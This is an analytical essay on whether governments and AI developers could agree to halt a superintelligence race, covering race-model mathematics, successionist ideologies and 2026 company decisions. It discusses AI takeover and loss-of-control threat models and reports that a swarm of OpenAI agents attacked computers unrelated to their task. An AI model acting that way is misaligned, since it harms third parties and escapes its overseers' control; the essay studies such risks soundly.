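The American philosopher Sidney Hook defended running the risk of nuclear war, and his reasons fit the fearful government much better than the hostile one. In the symposium *The Cold War and the West*, Hook (1962) wrote that the Cold War was about human freedom, including the freedom to say "no" to tyranny. He called the view that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd", since the West was then doing neither. He thought the balance of terror could last until both sides disarmed under controls, and that it would be a blessing if disarmament or stable arms control let the two systems compete peacefully. He insisted on controls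 because the Soviet Union had prepared nuclear tests while claiming to observe a moratorium.

So Hook would have signed a verified halt. He could favor one because he expected the West to do well in a peaceful contest. He thought the mere existence of a strong, open society across the border would always unsettle the Soviet regime.

His harder arguments concern what to do when no such agreement is available. If the fear of nuclear war justifies giving in, Hook argued, then those who died fighting Hitler and Mussolini could ask why anyone had expected them to die resisting evils that others now found tolerable. He also thought that surrender would be permanent. Resistance movements under Hitler could count on free countries elsewhere, but a Communist government with a nuclear monopoly, Hook wrote, could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or face destruction. Every argument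 for disarming would then become an argument for handing them over. The American Spectator's *Sidney Hook* (1984) praises his remark that it is better for jackals, but not for men, to be "a live jackal" than "a dead lion."

Much of this case rests on predictions. Hook called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to assume that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He also believed that Communist leaders expected to triumph without a war and would start one only if they were sure of an easy victory, so a firm West would probably never have to fight. He warned that unilateral disarmament could leave the West "both Red and Dead". Hook plainly rejected survival at any price, but he hardly needed to prefer the end of humanity to Communist rule, because he thought resistance carried little risk of ending humanity.

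The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who debated Hook on the subject, preferred domination to nuclear war. Christianity Today (1958), relying on a report in Time, attributed to him the view that nuclear disarmament would probably bring Communist domination but that this was better than the prospect of nuclear war, and was appalled. The Harvard Crimson, in a more careful account, said that Russell never advocated surrender in his book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*. The passage it chose as his most extreme was about the view that "No World is better than a Communist world".

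Hook pointed out that Russell had once urged the West to use its atomic monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union. The Crimson quotes Russell's explanation that he had always aimed to prevent a war in which both sides could cause a worldwide disaster. He thought peace required new methods once the Soviet Union had caught up.

The best argument for Russell's ranking is that a tyranny can soften or collapse, whereas extinction is permanent. Hook's imagined ultimatum is a serious answer, but he weakened it by observing that Soviet leaders were unsure of the loyalty of their own people, and even less sure of the nations they held captive. A regime with that problem may not last forever. The Soviet Union did collapse without a nuclear war, but it was facing a strong and armed West, as Hook had recommended, so its collapse is poor evidence about how long a Communist world government would have lasted.

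Superintelligence strengthens Hook's point about permanence. A ruler with superintelligence might not depend on the loyalty of soldiers, officials or anyone else. If so, there is less reason than in 1958 to hope that a tyranny will eventually end, and a government that thinks like Hook has more reason to fear a rival's victory.

### What the race models include

Models of AI races include a parameter for how much one side minds the other's success. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

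A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and it now wins with a slightly more dangerous system, which costs ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

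s = µ/(en),

so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams take full precautions and there is no risk. The table applies this formula with µ = 1, which means that the largest possible gap in capability equals the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions. The last row goes beyond the range that Armstrong and colleagues considered.

| Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
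|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 (extrapolated) | 75% | 90% |

Less enmity always means less risk in the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through shared technology, merged projects and common aims. They were more surprised that information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader cuts corners when it can see a rival close behind. If a halt relied on inspections that revealed each side's capabilities, and the halt then broke down, the race that followed could be more dangerous than the one before it.

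Armstrong and colleagues allow enmity to vary only from 0 to 1. They mention that teams with an enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to the other team's triumph, but they leave this case "beyond the scope" of the paper. The derivation above doesn't require this limit, and the risk keeps rising smoothly past it. The more important omission for a halt is that no team can choose to stop, so somebody always builds the AI. The fearful government has an enmity of 2 and the hostile government an enmity of 0.6, so the model leaves out the government that would sign a halt and includes the one that would refuse. Enmity measures how much a team prefers winning to losing, not how it feels about a world in which nobody has won.

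### A model in which states can pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that can either race or pause to make development as safe as possible. A state that races gains speed but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. This figure is loosely based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control.

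Four quantities determine what the states do. The winner's advantage, W, is the gap between winning safely, which is worth 1, and losing safely, which is worth 1 − W. It runs from 0 to 1 and reflects hostility between the states, how far the benefits spread to the loser, and how quickly victory turns into military power. The severity of a catastrophe, C, can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe (worth −C) can be far worse than losing. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When it is small, the more capable state almost always wins if both choose the same strategy.

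If one state pauses, the other does better to pause too when

C ≥ W × L × (1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1.

Here L is the state's chance of losing if both pause, s is the safety of racing (0.85), and B is (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing improves the odds of winning. A state is more willing to pause when catastrophe would be very bad for it, when losing is bearable, and when it is likely to win anyway. The threshold is stricter if the other state is racing. These thresholds produce four "strategic worlds", three of which can arise between equally matched states. The table gives their boundaries for three settings, calculated from the paper's formulas.

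| Setting | Preemption: both race | Trust: each pauses if the other does | Safe harmony: each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

The remaining world, subversion, requires a clear frontrunner. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the frontrunner's lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 in speed that a state gains by racing. If C is 2, the frontrunner pauses because it still has a 62% chance of winning against a laggard that races. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

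Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that it becomes more so as C rises. They believe perceptions of C are rising, and cite polls, experts' statements and new government institutes. Their conclusion usefully corrects the claim that every state must race whatever the danger, but it follows almost directly from the limits they set. Because W cannot exceed 1, losing safely is never worth less than 0, while catastrophe is worth −C. Catastrophe therefore never ranks above a rival's safe victory, and a large enough C makes pausing the better choice for any state in the model. The closest case to "better dead than red" in either paper is a tie between the two outcomes, which occurs at e = 1 in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and at W = 1 and C = 0 in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

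Neither model includes a party with such a preference, so neither can show that the preference is unlikely to cause deadlock. Raising the limit on W would not be enough to fix this. In the first row of the table, a state joins the other in pausing only if C is at least about 2.6W − 1. A state that prefers catastrophe to its rival's safe victory has a C below W − 1, so it can never meet that condition and would always race.

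That result depends on how the paper defines a pause, so it doesn't prove that "better dead than red" rules out a halt. When both states pause, one of them later builds superintelligence safely and wins. For equally matched states, pausing together therefore gives the rival a 50% chance of victory, which is more than a state with this preference will accept. An agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence would give the rival no such chance, so the fearful government would accept it. A model of whether such states could agree to a halt would need to allow the rival's victory to rank below catastrophe and include a separate value for an outcome in which nobody wins.

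### Whether racing defeats its own aim

Hook thought that standing firm would protect the West from both war and defeat, but several recent papers argue that racing to superintelligence would not protect a country from either. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two premises of those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival and security. They then describe three barriers between a racing state and victory.

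One is war. A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to escape nuclear retaliation, so nuclear-armed rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence. They would have a reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it was finished. A racing state avoids this danger only if its rivals fail to understand what is at stake, if it can hide an enormous project, or if its rivals expect to win the race themselves, in which case the racing state may well lose.

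A state that gets past its rivals may lose control of its own system. An AI able to overpower the armed forces of a great power could presumably overpower those of the country that built it. The very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage also makes control hardest. If the state keeps control, the people who run the system will have so much power at home that Katzke and Futerman doubt liberal democracy could survive. They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma.

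Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion but question one of these premises, that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. They concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible, partly because each side's behaviour affects the other's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

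These arguments are well suited to a government that fears defeat. If it comes to believe that it would win only 30% of the races that end safely, the value of a race falls from 0 to −0.28. It will then accept a halt with up to a 55% chance that the rival wins by cheating, instead of 37.5%. The argument about democracy lowers the value of a race by the same amount if the government decides that a victory which destroyed its own freedoms would be worth only 0.2. People who share Hook's view should find this persuasive, since he wanted to defend freedom.

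Warnings about extinction are less effective with this audience. If the risk of catastrophe doubles from 30% to 60%, the fearful government still values a race at exactly 0, because victory and defeat become less likely by the same amount. The negotiator who values the rival's victory at −2 would rather die than lose, so the higher risk raises the value he places on a race from −0.35 to −0.20. Both still prefer a reliable halt, but not because of the risk of extinction.

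In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) calls the competition to build AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose badly if either finishes. If he is right, a rival that secretly broke a halt would be more likely to destroy everybody than to rule them. One reader replied that the real disagreement was whether losing control of AI was a greater danger than nearly eternal authoritarianism. Tegmark answered that even somebody who thought authoritarian rule far more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He suggested that both sides could keep building AI they knew how to control and go on deterring each other with nuclear weapons, which is quite an attractive offer for a government that dreads defeat.

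The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* mostly does not apply to the hostile government, which is not seeking safety from its rival. Katzke and Futerman explicitly assume that states race to prevent threats to themselves, not to expand or gain hegemony. This may describe most advocates of racing, but Tegmark reports that some people in American and allied circles privately refer to their strategy as "crush China". If they mean it literally, a halt that left China secure would disappoint them even if it worked perfectly.

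The hostile government does not want to die, so it would still accept a halt if it thought a race carried more than about a 43% risk of catastrophe. It would also accept if it doubted that winning would eliminate its rival. Suppose the rival would survive half of the government's victories, an outcome the government values at 0.4. Victory is then worth 0.7 on average and a race 0.385, slightly less than the 0.4 it gets from a halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about domination are therefore more relevant here than any argument about the dangers of losing. Rendall and colleagues mention two reasons for such doubts. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles even from a superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

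In both cases the government signs because it has changed its mind about what a race would bring, though it wants the rival's defeat as much as before. Such evidence cannot persuade a government to sign if it would rather see everyone dead than leave its rival standing. Some have suspected this attitude in Fidel Castro during the missile crisis of 1962 and in Mao Zedong's remarks on nuclear war. If such a government values both a halt and the rival's victory at −0.2, a race is worth 0.28 at a 30% risk of catastrophe and 0.004 at a 99% risk. It would prefer even certain catastrophe, which it values at 0, to the halt.

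## Insisting on one particular future

The successionist among the three negotiators refuses a halt because of how she wants human history to end. She isn't trying to defeat a rival or escape an illness. Other people insist on different endings, and some of them would gladly sign a halt and argue only about when it expires.

### Four endings

The replacement of humans by AI has the best-known supporters. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Wall Street Journal writer that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He thought human extinction would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back.

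Google's co-founder Larry Page is known to hold such views only through other people's accounts. According to Slashdot's extracts from the book *Life 3.0*, he argued that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, repeats a report that he called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. What Page said in a heated argument with Musk is weak evidence of which agreements he would sign.

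Daniel Faggella, who interviews researchers about what should come after humanity, wants a "worthy successor". In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes his subject as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". One of his guests, the astronomer Martin Rees, adds the condition that these successors be conscious, in a conversation titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

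Torres (2026) points out in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but still expect biological humans to give way to posthumans. They want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, perhaps uploaded minds. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could either give rise to digital intelligence and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or find a way to merge with it, and he preferred to merge. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* calls this extinction. That label is debatable, since Altman hopes to still exist afterwards. Someone with that hope loses everything if an indifferent AI replaces him, so in a negotiation he resembles the dying woman more than the successionist.

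Others want a permanently human world without superintelligence. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up the most dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots, and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not go that far, and Kulveit allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover.

The investor Peter Thiel objects instead to the authority that might enforce a halt. In a series of lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he described the Antichrist as someone who would win control of the world by promising to protect people from catastrophe. He sees both a world state and Armageddon as dangers and hopes to avoid both, so he has not plainly said that he would choose Armageddon. But he told the columnist Ross Douthat that AI development should go ahead because the alternative was stagnation.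 *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the same interview, in which Thiel hesitated for some time before agreeing that the human race should survive. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

Sutton also objects to central control, but not on theological grounds. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urges people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety". According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

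A few people want human life to end and do not care whether AI follows. The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. A person who exists suffers, which is bad. If she had never existed, the absence of her suffering would be good, and the absence of her pleasures would deprive nobody. Benatar concludes that humanity should die out by having no more children, but not that anyone may kill.

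### Welcoming an ending and bringing it about

Benatar's restraint matters more to a negotiator than his ranking of outcomes. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Its leader preached a coming apocalypse, which the sect expected its followers to survive. Its ideal future was therefore in one respect less bleak than Benatar's, but the sect was far more dangerous than he is.

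Successionists also differ in how far they would go. Sutton has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI took over and killed everyone, but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Taken literally, that condition rules out nearly every fast route to replacement, since most people would refuse. Page, if the reports are accurate, went further and objected to restraining AI at all. Neither man is known to have proposed harming anyone.

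However, people can build superintelligence without violent intent, and even without wanting the result. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expects AI to rule over humans permanently. He said that this was "not my preferred outcome" but that nobody could now stop superintelligence. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that this kind of resignation is more common among scientists and executives than a wish for extinction. If so, many of the people whose work could replace humanity are not successionists, and a halt they found credible would suit them.

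The computer scientist Jaron Lanier estimates that few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do are very influential. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, a writer who studies AI developers similarly says that so few people can build the most capable models that their private beliefs may settle matters for everyone else. A professor who merely welcomes humanity's replacement by AI is not a required party, but the head of a company that could build superintelligence alone might be, even if he welcomes replacement less.

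### Three questions about structure

Whether a deal is possible depends less on how strange the desired future is than on the answers to three questions. Does its holder care when it happens, or only whether it ever does? Would part of the world, or of space, be enough? Is more of it always better? The table gives answers for a typical holder of each view, though individuals will differ.

| Ending | When or whether | Part or all | More counts for more? | A thirty-year halt |
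|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful handover to a worthy successor | Whether | Part may be enough | Sometimes | Acceptable if it is likely to end |
| Fastest possible growth of AI | When | All | Yes | Unacceptable |
| Permanently human world | Whether (never AI) | All | No | Acceptable, but too short |
| No global authority | Whether (never) | All | No | Acceptable without a central enforcer |
| End of human life | Both | Each life avoided counts | Yes | Depends on the means allowed |

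A patient successionist might value a worthy successor at 1, whenever it arrives, and everything else at 0. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) She thinks a race has a 40% chance of producing one. A thirty-year halt would raise that to 90% if it ended, but she sees only a 60% chance that it ever would. The halt is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to her, compared with 0.4 for the race, so she signs the agreement to halt. She would refuse if the chance of the halt ending were below about 44%, because the halt would then probably be permanent and would be worth less to her than the race.

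An impatient successionist shares all these estimates but discounts the future by 3% a year. A successor that arrives in thirty years is worth only about 0.41 to him, which reduces the value of the halt to 0.22. He therefore refuses it, as he would at any discount rate above about 1%.

A successionist can believe that each year of delay wastes an enormous amount of value and still be willing to wait. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that if a flourishing civilisation could fill much of space, every second of delay loses vast value. But the civilisation could also last an extremely long time, so Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Suppose a patient successionist expects her successor to flourish for a billion years. A thirty-year delay would lose 0.000003% of the total,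 so even a minute improvement in the odds would justify it. A successionist who can't accept the delay either discounts the future, wants to see the handover himself, or believes that waiting won't improve the successor.

Whether someone would settle for part of the future matters most when others want something incompatible. A successionist who wants AI civilisations to exist somewhere could leave Earth to humans, and an agreement to divide space between value systems might satisfy both sides. Page's reported wish to "let the best minds win" is harder to accommodate, because a reserve for humans would limit the contest. Someone who wants a permanently human world would also reject a division if he thinks it is wrong to create AI minds anywhere, but a border he trusted would be enough if he only wants to protect his own community.

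The next table shows how large a guaranteed share of the future each kind of holder would need before giving up a 60% chance of all of it. That share depends on how strongly the holder wants more.

| How the holder values a share | Smallest certain share that is at least as good |
|---|---|
| Every extra part counts as much as the last | 60% |
| Extra parts count for less and less (the square root of the share) | 36% |
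| One hundredth of the future is enough | 1% |
| Only the whole counts | 100% |

The effective accelerationism movement has an unusually open-ended aim, with no obvious end point. In a manifesto that Kulveit quotes, the movement's founder, who writes as Beff Jezos, claims that the universe favours matter that captures more free energy, and he wants to help this process along.

Actors who always want more of the future can still reach a deal. Suppose two parties each value the future in proportion to their share of it. If they race, one has a 60% chance of getting everything, the other has a 30% chance, and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Both would prefer a 65–35 split to racing. If each insists on the whole, they could draw lots at 65–35 odds, as Fearon suggested for indivisible stakes, provided the loser could be trusted to comply.

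That proviso is harder to meet when one party wants something never to happen. Replacement only has to happen once, so people who want a permanently human world must prevent it in every later century. A patient successionist and an opponent of all superintelligence can therefore both sign a thirty-year halt, each expecting to get their way when it ends. They would disagree about whether the halt should be renewable. Negotiators who need both signatures should leave that question open, although the uncertainty might drive away older people who need to know that the halt will end.

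For people like Thiel, duration matters less than enforcement. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles under a 1987 treaty, and each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases, without involving a world authority. An AI agreement enforced this way could satisfy someone who objects only to a global state, but not someone who regards any worldwide restriction on technology as a step towards one.

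Someone who wants human life to end also has an interest in a halt, though a less obvious one. If she shares Benatar's objection to killing, she cannot accept a race that could kill everyone against their will. Even if she cares only about reducing suffering, a halt may be better for her than a race. Suppose she values extinction at 0, the present world at −1, and a world full of suffering digital minds at −100. If a race has a 30% chance of causing extinction, more than about a 0.3% chance of creating the world of suffering digital minds, and otherwise leaves things as they are, it is worse for her than a halt. Only someone who is confident that the AI would kill everyone and then create no suffering of its own has a clear reason to refuse a halt.

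### The argument for replacement

Successionists rarely set out their case in full. Its strongest version has four premises:

1. A mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or on silicon.
2. AI minds could live much better lives, and make much wiser decisions, than humans ever will.
3. If so, humans should give way to them, even at the cost of extinction.
4. The AI that people are on course to build would lead to such minds.

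The claim about silicon has a respectable basis. Moral concern has widened to include people of other races and, increasingly, animals, and successionists see a preference for biology as one more prejudice. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but also thinks it unsound to flatly deny that AI could matter morally. However, nobody yet understands consciousness well enough to know whether a given machine is conscious. If it is not, replacing humanity with it could irreversibly destroy everything of value. Even if AIs matter as much as humans do, that is a reason to treat them well, not to let them replace humanity.

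Promising better lives and wiser decisions requires some standard of "better". Successionists who choose complexity as the standard have a problem, because on one common mathematical definition nothing is more complex than random noise. Forethought, a research organisation, makes a more careful case that AIs could come to make much better decisions than people, and that humans should hand over to AIs willing to revise their values through careful philosophy. On this view, locking in something close to today's values would probably lose almost all the value the future could have. The argument is about who should decide, and it does not require anyone to die. Forethought also discusses the possibility that the AIs would discover moral truths that humans found alien and awful.

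In *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, Vaccari (2019) disputes the idea that present people have a reason to pursue a posthuman life because it would be superior. That reason would require a universal foundation for value, connecting what humans care about to what posthumans would care about, and Vaccari argues that attempts to provide one fail. The objection works well against goods that no human could recognise, but less well against familiar ones, such as less pain, which a human can want for another kind of mind without sharing its outlook.

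The least convincing step in the successionist argument is from "AI would be better" to "humans should give way". A family doesn't have to give up its home because another family would be happier there. Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humans would in practice require force or trickery. A successionist could answer that loyalty to humans ten thousand years from now is arbitrary, since they will be strangers too. That may weaken the case for preserving the species forever, but it doesn't justify killing the people alive at the handover. Sutton said extinction would be acceptable if humans were holding the universe back, but they might not be if it has room for both humans and AI.

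Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some future succession might be desirable, then acting as if the successions likely to happen by default were good. The charge is serious because a race to build AI selects for speed and commercial success, not for consciousness or wisdom. Faggella at least accepts that the kind of successor matters, and his conversation with Wright (2026) covered succession scenarios to avoid. Anyone who takes the four premises seriously would want to know whether a machine was conscious and wise before letting it replace humans. Nobody can currently find this out, so the best argument for replacement also supports a halt fairly well.

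Sutton's main argument is that succession to AI, or to people augmented by it, is inevitable, whether or not it is good. He told Patel that no government or consensus unites humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and then reach superintelligence, and that the most intelligent things will eventually gain resources and power. Patel accepted all of this but still wanted to know what kind of change he was being asked to welcome, as he would have before supporting a revolution against the tsar.

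He may have conceded too much, because a halt needs agreement among the few states and companies able to build superintelligence, not a united humanity, and rival states have signed arms treaties without sharing a government. James O'Sullivan, whose essay is excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, warns that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. Inevitability is also an odd reason to hurry, since a patient successionist loses little by waiting for a better succession if one is certain to come "over time".

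### Why the idea spreads

If the argument is this weak, something else must explain its appeal, and Kulveit looks to the discomfort of people who build AI. Most of them know the basic arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet they work to make it more capable, and hardly anyone wants to see themselves as a villain. They may also grieve at the thought that machines will make human achievements irrelevant, and they have learned from the past few centuries that technical progress usually improves life. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort by letting them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and the loss of humanity as a good outcome.

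On this account, the ideology can develop without anyone designing it. People combine existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice, and the image of AIs as children. Combinations spread if they ease the discomfort. Kulveit suggests that chatbots may now contribute to this process, because those that convince users they are conscious attract protection and attention.

One reader of Kulveit's post objected that a similar story could discredit almost any belief. For example, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that worrying about AI risk appeals to people because it makes them feel they have a secret, momentous insight. The reader thought that most successionists had reached their view at least partly by reasoning, and that such explanations easily turn into personal attacks. Kulveit replied that successionism's spread needs explaining because it doesn't help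 people predict events or solve practical problems. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the versions he describes, and that ethics is so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything.

In his reply, Kulveit explains why he finds the puzzle interesting, but he does not show that relief from discomfort is the answer. He offers no survey or experiment, and Lanier's recollections of dinner conversations are only anecdotes. But the theory could be tested. Kulveit expects the tension to be greatest among the people closest to developing AGI, so successionism should be more common among those building the most capable models than among engineers with similar training and philosophical views who work on something else.

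## Telling a fixed preference from a belief or a bluff

Asking engineers whether they are successionists works only if they answer honestly, and a negotiator usually has to judge people by what they do. But people who want very different things can behave the same way.

Suppose success is worth 1 and catastrophe 0. If the chance of catastrophe is p, going ahead is worth 1 − p. A person who values waiting at w goes ahead when 1 − p is greater than w, so her risk threshold is 1 − w. Suppose an optimist values waiting at 0.6 and a gambler values it at 0.1. The optimist goes ahead if the risk is below 40%, and the gambler if it is below 90%. If both believe the risk is 10%, both go ahead, so their actions don't distinguish them. Evidence that convinced them the risk was 50% would stop the optimist but not the gambler.

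Distrust can produce the same conduct. Suppose a government assigns a value of 0.6 to a halt that everyone keeps and 0.2 to its rival's safe success. It thinks the risk of catastrophe is 50% and is certain that its rival will carry on. Stopping alone is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to it, while racing with even chances of winning is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so it races. A bluffer would also like a halt and trusts its rival to keep one, but pretends not to care about catastrophe in the hope of a better offer.

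| Actor | Value of a halt that everyone keeps | Estimate of the risk | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.6 | 10% | Evidence that the risk is above 40% |
| Gambler | 0.1 | 10% | Evidence that the risk is above 90%, or a deal worth more than 0.9 |
| Distrustful racer | 0.6 | 50% | Proof that its rival will stop too |
| Bluffer | 0.6 | 50% | Realising that no better offer is coming |

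Only the gambler's preferences could be irreconcilable with a halt.

### Tests that could separate them

One test is to ask an actor to say in advance what would make it stop. The optimist can truthfully answer "a 40% risk", but the gambler can say the same without meaning it, because it doesn't have to act on the answer yet. The answer becomes useful later, if the risk reaches 40% and everyone can see whether the actor stops. The condition has to be precise, because no one can show that a company broke a promise to stop "if it becomes unsafe" when the company decides what "unsafe" means.

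Another test is whether an actor stops when its own estimate of the risk rises. An actor that goes ahead at 10% and stops at 50% must value waiting at between 0.5 and 0.9. One that continues at 50% either values waiting at less than 0.5 or expects others to continue, so the test works badly on actors that race because they distrust others.

It also works badly when evidence that AI is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful. One participant in an online debate about banning advanced AI observed that a system able to depose governments within hours sounds, to an official, like a weapon to get immediately. Suppose an alarming incident convinces the optimist that the risk is 50%, but also that success would be worth twice what he had thought. Waiting is now worth 0.3 of a success instead of 0.6, so the highest risk he will accept rises from 40% to 70%, and he keeps going even though his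 preferences haven't changed.

The remaining test is whether an actor will commit to a sacrifice. The commitment is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere actor would lose too much by making it. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 0.05 to any AI company. A sincere company would lose 0.01 from a six-week delay and an insincere one would lose 0.03, so both would accept it. They would lose 0.04 and 0.25 from a one-year delay, so only the sincere company would accept it.

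### What the companies did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that after its agents behaved alarmingly, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks, then released it to a limited set of users.

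This shows that OpenAI will sometimes pause without waiting for its rivals, but almost anybody would accept so short a pause. A dying negotiator with a 10% yearly chance of death has about a 0.4% chance of dying in any two weeks, so she would take a two-week pause if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.6%. She would still refuse a thirty-year halt. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to fix a product that attacked strangers' computers.

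Anthropic's chief executive changed his public position that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that he feared that a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

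In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought the models were so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind about both the danger and what waiting would achieve. He also has personal reasons to hurry. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still wants to slow down, which suggests that someone can strongly want faster cures and still accept a delay.

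All this fits the optimist quite well, but it also fits a company protecting its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The investor David Sacks also complained that if companies didn't want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to, without first demanding their preferred regulations.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely, and he says of his company that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If he means it, some level of risk would make him stop. But the condition is too vague to test, because he gives no level of risk and no measurement. A person could believe that safe AI is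 possible and still think there is a 40% chance of disaster.

Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks a careful company can reduce the risk for everyone by showing rivals what is possible and pressing them to copy it. If so, his decision to build AI reveals little about his risk threshold. Suppose the race carries a 40% risk without his company and a 30% risk with it. Even a person who valued a halt at 0.9, and so had a threshold of 10%, would join the race if no halt were available, because joining is worth 0.7 and staying out is worth 0.6. But any company can justify joining the race this way, and Amodei accepts that leading the field also speeds it up.

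### How much Anthropic gave up

Anthropic has since delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes Amodei's essay, no safety incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress on security and alignment is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

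The delay is better evidence than the September essay, because slowing down alone gives away some of Anthropic's lead, while a slowdown that binds everyone could protect it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, Anthropic may have sacrificed little. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, and better protection of its models is commercially useful anyway. An extension in January would be more convincing, particularly if Google kept releasing models.

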